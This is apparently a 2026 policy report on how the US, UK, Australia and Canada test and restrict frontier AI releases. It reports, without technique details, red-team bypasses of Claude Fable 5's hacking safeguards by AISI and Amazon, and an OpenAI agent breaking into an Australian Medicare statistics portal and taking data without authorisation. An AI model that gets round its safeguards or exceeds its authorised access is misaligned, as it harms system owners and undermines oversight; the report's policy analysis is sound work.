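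Pressure to publish the framework grew over the following weeks. On 1 September the legal group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for records on the framework, the legal authority behind it and the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In its suit over Biden's order, the conservative group had also demanded records about legal authority. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then signed a letter, first reported by Semafor, arguing that the government had a basic responsibility to share the parameters of its reviews. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

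Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well, or badly, on them, and a detailed benchmark might show attackers which skills officials fear most. These reasons do not apply to the rules on confidentiality, the list of participants or the way officials choose trusted partners. Being chosen is valuable because early access to a powerful model gives a company an advantage over its competitors. Allies also need to know the rules. In August Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners. Without the text of the framework, British officials could not tell whether the September request to withhold new models from AISI followed from it or departed from it.

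The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is placed to catch a mistake. Publication alone would not solve this problem. The federation would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal would add some delay, but it would let someone check the NSA's work without making the test public.

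### The administration's reasons, and how voluntary the scheme is

The administration explained its reasons in a fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It argues that American companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them instead of burdening them with rules. It contrasts this with Biden's "top-down" approach. It also says that the country has to deploy the best and safest technology quickly to defeat threats, and that it does not pick winners and losers.

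A licensing office can take years to write its rules, while models change in months. CAISI made its agreements flexible for this reason, and it had tested dozens of models while Congress was still debating whether to give it a legal basis. Licensing could also delay access for the hospitals and utilities that most need a strong model to find their own vulnerabilities. And with $10 million a year, CAISI could not have run a trustworthy licensing system.

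The claim about winners and losers is less convincing, because under the order officials help to choose which organisations get a covered model first. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved access case by case. In effect, the government set a condition on release, though not a legally binding one.

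Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was in effect running a system of "soft compliance". She said that once officials decide a model threatens national security, the company cannot realistically refuse. She may be overstating this, since a company could sue the government. But a developer that had just seen the Commerce Department restrict a competitor's models would have good reason to agree to a request.

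The American situation is nearly the reverse of the British one, in which ministers have implied a power that nobody holds. The White House disclaims a power to license models, while officials use other laws, and the threat of them, to influence releases. This approach can stop a dangerous model faster than the British one, but it leaves companies unsure what the government will allow. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted Congress to replace instructions that kept changing with public rules.

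### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another part of the government, has used a compulsory power more openly. It enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy and can issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. The FTC had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

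CAISI might want much of the same information, but it can only request it. If a company refuses an FTC subpoena, the commission can ask a court to enforce it. The FTC did not need a new AI law for this, because it could already investigate unfair or deceptive practices. For instance, a company that tells customers its safeguards are strong may have to show that it had grounds for the claim.

The FTC's power over frontier models is limited because it must connect its questions to a possible breach of consumer law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has described it honestly. The investigation also concerns past incidents. The FTC can demand documents about a model, but these are a poor substitute for testing it, which is not the FTC's speciality. CAISI specialises in testing but cannot demand evidence. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs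 and changes to the design of its models, which suggests that it takes the commission's powers seriously.

### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to make CAISI permanent without giving it any power over developers. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers could still decline its requests. In the Senate, a bill by the Republican Todd Young (S 3952) would also establish the center in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

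The Science Committee's main disagreement was about money. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 figure. He called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The bill would not guarantee the $20 million, because an authorisation only sets a ceiling and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

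Obernolte was also working on a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would combine a legal basis for CAISI with provisions on frontier safety, and would override many state AI laws. Overriding those laws is a serious drawback if the federal provisions turn out to be weak, since states have passed binding rules while Congress has not. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House and revisions that Trahan proposed in November would add outside evaluation and orders to correct problems. A corrective order that applied before release could work as a blocking power, because the developer would have to fix the fault before releasing the model. If the order applied only after release, it would be closer to a recall.

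The "kill switch" bill would give the government the clearest power to block a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after the news of the Hugging Face hack. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

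CAISI would get neither power. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the homeland security department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The bill is aimed at emergencies, so it would do little about a model that testers thought dangerous but that had not yet caused an emergency. A shutdown order would not stop copies of an open model running on other people's computers. Still, the bill would replace an improvised use of export controls with a power Congress had designed for the purpose.

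A framework released on 7 October by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would start earlier in a model's life. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. The framework would in effect create an access power. Independent auditors would check that companies complied, and developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report incidents, such as a model improving itself unsafely without human instruction. An aide told Roll Call that national security agencies might be best at testing for weapons knowledge, while outside testers might have more expertise in whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

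Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, and how it would be enforced is undecided. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, which would punish a company that broke the standards but would not necessarily stop a release. Cantwell earlier co-sponsored Young's bill for voluntary standards, so she has moved towards compulsory ones. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, which leaves some room for agreement on outside testing.

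The companies disagree with one another as well. 高 reports that Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block high-risk models, and opposes overriding state safety laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. OpenAI wants one national standard in place of state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on models and say that open models increase competition and help defenders. Some developers would therefore resist compulsory testing, as some ministers and officials say, but at least one of the most important, Anthropic, supports it.

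None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms should improve the prospects for compulsory testing, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

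## June 2026: Claude Fable 5 is tested, released and withdrawn

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an order under export law to force Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 off the market, three days after it went on sale. British and American testers had examined the model beforehand, but the order did not come from them. No American statute at the time required AI models to be approved before release.

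Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. In its launch announcement of 9 June, it described Fable 5 as the version for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations, and if they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. The other form, Mythos 5, lacks the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use powerful models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The worry was that someone would get round Fable's safeguards and gain the abilities of Mythos.

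### What AISI found before the release

AISI tested the model's capabilities and, separately, its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the two models, reprints AISI's findings.

AISI tested the capabilities of early versions of Mythos 5 on practice computer networks. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, but never finished. AISI judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. Nobody was defending the practice networks, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against a company with an alert security team.

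AISI tested the final launch version of Fable's hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a bypass that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they had extended the bypass to longer tasks, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these "interim results from a compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It also warned against comparing Fable's safeguards with those of other models by how long they took to bypass, because its testers had been adapting their methods as they went.

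AISI had therefore shown that the safeguards could fail, but not that an attacker could use the failure to carry out a complete attack. AISI made no recommendation about the release in its statement.

According to Hansard, the member of the Lords who raised AISI's findings on 16 June claimed that both models had weaknesses, including some that could let someone extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. AISI's statement on the safeguards covers only hacking, so it does not support the claim about dangerous substances. AISI's testers also did not need a way round Mythos 5's hacking safeguards, because Anthropic had deliberately removed them.

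Anthropic's account was accurate but flattering. The company distinguishes a bypass that works for one task from a "universal" one, which unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. At launch it said that no outside tester had found a universal bypass for long tasks, although AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial testing period. Three days later, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that nobody had found a universal bypass but left out AISI's progress. The member and the company can both be right on the central point, because AISI had found a way round the safeguards, but not a universal one.

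Anthropic had other evidence that the safeguards were strong. In a public contest, attackers made about 100,000 attempts and found two bypasses, each for a single task. But they attacked similar safeguards on the older model, without the automated tools that a serious attacker would use. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for only "several days" against continuous attack by top experts, and relied on monitoring to catch people who got through. The plan was defensible, but only Anthropic decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

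### From a phone call to a shutdown

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the US government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object. CEPA, a policy institute, later described Fable 5 as "reviewed and cleared by the government before launch". No official had the job of clearing the model, so "cleared" is too strong a word for the absence of objections.

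On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party. He wanted the tests to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI research that could speed up the other dangers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

By then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable. They found a bypass that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the finding during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott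 Bessent, and he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials.

An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. The two sides agree that Anthropic thought the finding minor and would not withdraw Fable over it, but they disagree about whether officials gave the company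 enough warning and information to judge the danger for itself.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter said the company would need a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all users.

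### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor in the United States can count as an export to the visitor's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick's letter therefore applied to foreign users in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as to customers overseas.

The order to stop supplying Fable to foreigners took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could be sure of complying only by shutting off access for everyone, including Americans.

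The export control worked as a recall, but largely by accident. A developer that checked every user's passport could have complied and kept selling Fable to American citizens, including criminals. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous model from everyone would need a different law.

AISI could only report the bypass it had found. Amazon had no legal power either, but its chief executive was able to speak to the treasury secretary, and the model was withdrawn the next day. Commerce had the power to act on what it heard. British users also lost access to the model. According to Nolan, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it.

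### The government's fear and Anthropic's objection

In his letter, Lutnick said the reason was the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of the earlier Mythos model. They had approved 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

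The government's fear was reasonable. A model that can take over a weakly defended network would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and AISI had measured that ability. AISI's interim results support the fear better than Amazon's report does, because AISI's testers had got the model to carry out several steps of an attack and were still making progress.

On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass and that the letter gave no specifics. It argued that withdrawing models on that basis would essentially stop new releases across the industry, because no developer can make safeguards that always hold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models could write the same demonstration code, including one of the company's smallest models and a Chinese model. If that is right, the Amazon bypass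 would have given a Chinese spy nothing that was not already available in China.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. Many of them had a practical interest, because defenders had lost the model too. The NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, also lost access.

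### Access returns in stages

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The government made its first concession on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. It was sensible to release the version with fewer safeguards first, because the government knew who the users were and most of them were defending infrastructure.

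On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic had made in return: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it interrupted harmless coding work more often. Access to Fable resumed on 1 July.

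The government had first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, but it settled for much less. Either officials had learned during the talks that this demand was unrealistic, or they had used it as an opening position. Outsiders could not tell which, because there was no published standard.

### What "analyze and approve" meant

Announcing the decision, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Different offices did the analysing and the approving, and neither was carrying out a review that the law required for AI models. Lutnick's phrase makes the episode sound like a medicines regulator finishing its review of a drug.

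CAISI did at least some of the analysis. Anthropic says that the US government helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. After the order, CAISI's researchers tested the improved safeguards. Anthropic says they had also tested the old ones and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". It does not say when they reached that view of the old safeguards. If it was before 12 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the model after its own testers had judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

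A House committee hearing in July did little to clear this up. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was a job for CAISI. He did not establish that CAISI had assessed the Amazon finding before Lutnick signed the letter, barely a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. Commerce normally consults the state, defence and energy departments about an export licence, but he said a letter imposing a licence requirement did not need their agreement.

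As for approval, Lutnick had removed a restriction he had imposed 18 days earlier. He had not certified that Fable was safe, and no law required his approval for a model that Anthropic sold only to Americans. His statement is better described as an exaggeration of what his department's power covered than as conflation in the sense used here, because the department had just shown that it could take the model away.

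### Does export law reach a chatbot?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

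Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave officials factual grounds for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But a rule about particular countries is a strange basis for a ban on all foreigners, and the firm knew of no precedent for such a ban. It also found no earlier case of Commerce treating a model itself as controlled technology. Previous policy had concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone could copy and run elsewhere.

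The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes up the harder question of whether using a model counts as exporting it. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the code. The bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and three of its advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

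Commerce could reply that access to a model, unlike access to ordinary cloud software, may give away part of the technology. A rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train a new one on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay answers that the rules already deal with a similar risk. The deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

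Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for making or using a controlled item. Some of a model's answers might fit that definition, and the company releases those answers to users. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority "plausible" while the facts remained unclear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". He was partly concerned about free speech, because courts have sometimes given published code constitutional protection.

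Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left Legion with little to win and made a ruling less likely. Anthropic had obeyed the order within five hours on 12 June, despite disagreeing with it and despite the doubts about its legality.

### OpenAI waits for permission

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. It restricted the model's first release after direct pressure from Lutnick. He spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even after the company had shared its plan for a limited launch. Altman told staff in a memo that this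 was "not our preferred long term model".

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it had told the government who they were. An Associated Press report published by The Journal, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, said the administration had approved the partners. If OpenAI only gave officials the names, it still chose the partners itself.

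OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). In a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it also complained that the process kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a full release. CAISI ran further tests, and on 7 July the company got what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light". GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman then spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent.

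### Pressure in place of a statute

Commerce acted against Fable within about a day of Jassy's call to Bessent, while Congress had failed for years to pass anything. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed might have prevented serious attacks, and a statute requiring weeks of consultation before any order would have been worse.

The pressure also increased cooperation, at least for a while. When the controls ended, Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this continued existing work, but the offer still counts against the claim that compulsion makes developers secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that in the long run the order could discourage companies from telling the government about their models.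 Companies may well give officials the access they ask for while becoming more careful about what they volunteer.

The episode caused confusion about the rules. Less than two weeks after the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Another source called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic, which was already in a court fight with the Pentagon, or extreme caution about national security. A published threshold would have helped settle the question, because people could have checked whether officials applied it to Anthropic's competitors.

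Officials treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but in OpenAI's case they were in one way harder to hold to account. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had a date, a legal basis and a signature, so a customer could challenge it in court within two weeks. OpenAI's customers had only a request to challenge, and the company had chosen to accept it. Officials did not need a legal basis for the request or have to show that GPT-5.6 was dangerous.

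The pressure on OpenAI also depended at least partly on the law. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. If a court ruled that access to a model is not an export, that threat would be much weaker, and so would the requests that depend on it.

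Both companies wanted a more settled process. Anthropic went furthest. Even on the night of the shutdown, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. A large company can afford such rules more easily than a small rival, so its support is partly self-interested, but the rules would also have given it a standard to meet before launch. Kessler told the committee he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". His department had kept its power to reimpose the controls on Anthropic, and the law firm Spencer Fane called the settlement a ceasefire. Anthropic's cooperation with government testers is still formally voluntary, but the company now risks another letter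 if it refuses.

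## Australia and Canada: testing institutes where binding AI laws stalled

Australia and Canada both proposed binding rules for AI before they opened testing institutes, but neither country adopted them. Australian ministers chose to drop their proposal, while Canada's bill lapsed when the prime minister resigned.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government published a paper proposing ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to test their systems, monitor them after release, certify their compliance and keep records that outsiders could check. The rules would have covered advanced general-purpose models as well as particular uses, so they would have applied to frontier developers. The government also issued voluntary guardrails that year, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI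 Plan*.

Ed Husic, the minister responsible, said in January 2025 that the mandatory guardrails were in their final stages, but he then left the post. In August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against them. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reports that the commission preferred existing laws that apply to any technology because it did not want to discourage innovation.

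Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. The day before, his officials had written in a briefing that the government would soon announce its position on regulating AI, with the institute as "a key element of Australia’s regulatory approach to AI". The briefing was later released as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026).

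The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. In the chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the government said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that existing regulators would keep their responsibilities. It was setting up the institute "to support this approach".

The government therefore dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law and the institute instead. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* concluded that there would be no standalone AI act and that the 2024 guardrails would not become mandatory. The legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal". The government promised to "respond to challenges as they arise" (quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*), but it set no date or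 condition for returning to the guardrails, so it is hard to call them deferred.

### How ministers described the institute

Around the time of the announcement, the ABC presenter Sabra Lane reminded Ayres that Husic had spent a year consulting on specific laws and said mandatory rules were nearly ready. In the transcript, *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Ayres said he was "building on the work" of Husic and his team, and that the institute was "an important component of the government's approach here". He did not say the government was about to abandon the rules.

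This exchange meets the test for conflation, though less clearly than the British minister's answer about Fable. Lane asked about binding rules, and Ayres cited the institute. He presented it as a continuation of Husic's work, which implied that it would do some of what the rules would have done. But no Australian body had a general power to make frontier developers submit their models for testing. Ayres had not invented the institute as a substitute for the rules, since Australia had committed to one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, four months before the guardrails paper.

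In the official announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Taken literally, this credits the institute with a power that belongs to other bodies, such as the consumer and online safety regulators. It is not conflation in the strict sense, because those bodies can enforce the existing laws.

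Some people expected Australia's new AI safety hub to make businesses follow the law. Dudley-Nicholson wrote in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that it would be "ensuring businesses do not break" Australia's AI rules. Canberra Daily reported that Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected it to play an important role in holding technology companies accountable and making sure they complied with the law.

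By July 2026 the government was describing the institute more accurately. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech titled *AI Safety Forum* that it worked closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". He then compared AI with aviation, saying that aircraft need a certificate of airworthiness before they fly and that unaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend) should not enter critical infrastructure. But an aviation authority can refuse a certificate, while the Australian institute has no power to grant or refuse one.

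### What the Australian institute has to work with

The government gave the institute A$29.9 million, or US$19.5 million, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). That is less than a quarter of what Britain's AISI receives in a year. When Lane asked how many people would work at the institute, Ayres did not give a number. Kate Conroy heads the institute, and Charlton said her team included people who had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind.

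The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department and has no statute of its own. It says it works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, so it has no power to require them to give it access.

Officials planned to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. In July Charlton said that the institute was already testing such models "with technical partners", and had begun in its first month. That wording leaves unclear how much the institute can do alone. Its partners include Australia's signals intelligence agency and CSIRO, the national science agency. In May the institute signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods and expertise, which should save its small team from having to develop its own methods.

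Much of the published testing that Australia has contributed to comes from joint exercises with other countries. Researchers in these exercises tested how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or create cyber threats. The exercises improve testing methods, but they are not pre-release tests of a particular model.

The institute has also worked with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. One agent might also pass a malicious instruction to another, and no single company would see the whole chain. The government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, reported in July that this project was complete. The subject suits a small institute because researchers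 can study it without a developer's unreleased model. A second project, with CSIRO, is about how people can oversee and verify very capable systems.

### Whether existing law was enough

Charlton gave the most direct argument against new rules when he and Ayres announced the institute. He said that any rules made then would "unquestionably be out of date" in six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning (transcript, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). In July he added that consumer, medical, workplace and online safety regulators already understood their sectors and could act faster under existing laws, and that their powers could be strengthened where necessary.

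The argument about sectors, which British ministers also make, is the better of the two. The argument about speed applies to detailed technical rules, such as a list of tests every model must pass. It applies much less well to a duty to report a serious incident, which would make sense however the models changed. The 2024 guardrails were mostly broad duties of this kind.

Critics doubted that the existing laws were adequate. The Greens senator David Shoebridge said Australians deserved "real protections, not glib assurances" (Australian Mining Review, *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*). MinterEllison noted that businesses would have to keep working through a "complex regulatory patchwork". An academic quoted by the science news service Scimex (2025) worried that companies would conclude they could put profit before safety, and wanted sustained funding for the institute.

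The critics gained a much stronger example on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance system, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It apologised for the breach and for its slow response. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (Associated Press, in The New Indian Express, 2026).

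Sector regulators are poorly placed to deal with an incident like this, in which a developer lost control of its own agent and the government was the victim. Nobody was using AI to treat a patient or sell a product. The direct harm may have been small, since the information taken has since been made public, but ministers did not know about the incident for three months.

### Australia returns to binding rules

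The government had begun to change course before it learned of the breach. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. White & Case took this to mean that the government had decided AI needed purpose-built regulation. That was true of data centres, which would have to pay for new power supplies and use water efficiently. The announcement, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests*, also promised to protect artists' work from use in training without their control, but it covered what a dangerous model might do in much less detail.

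Later that month six ministers listed their priorities for consumer safety, including changes to privacy and consumer law and a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their products to prevent harm. Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed interest but said most of the priorities were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. A duty of care would still place an obligation on companies, which the institute cannot do.

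Albanese went much further on 10 November, announcing a regulator that would enforce safety and security standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. Those that failed to comply would face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

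Compulsory evaluation would be an access power, which the institute lacks. Albanese did not describe a power to delay or block a release. But the standards would require companies to manage serious risks, which could come close to a blocking power if the regulator could enforce that requirement before launch. It is undecided whether the institute or private testers would carry out the evaluations.

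Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", but the European Union moved earlier. His plan revives part of the guardrails that the government dropped in 2025. Those would have applied to many businesses using AI in high-risk settings, while the new standards concern a narrower group, frontier companies. The government was preparing these standards less than a year after Charlton, one of its members, had argued that any rules would soon be obsolete. Until Parliament passes them, Australia's testing body still depends on developers' consent.

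### Canada loses its bill and keeps its institute

Canada had got further with legislation. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm. The minister would have had access powers, to demand records and order audits, and a blocking power, to order a company to stop using a system or offering it to others where there was a serious risk of imminent harm. The heaviest fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

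The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill, and that the industry minister, whose job includes promoting Canadian AI companies, would enforce the law. In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have extended the bill to general-purpose systems.

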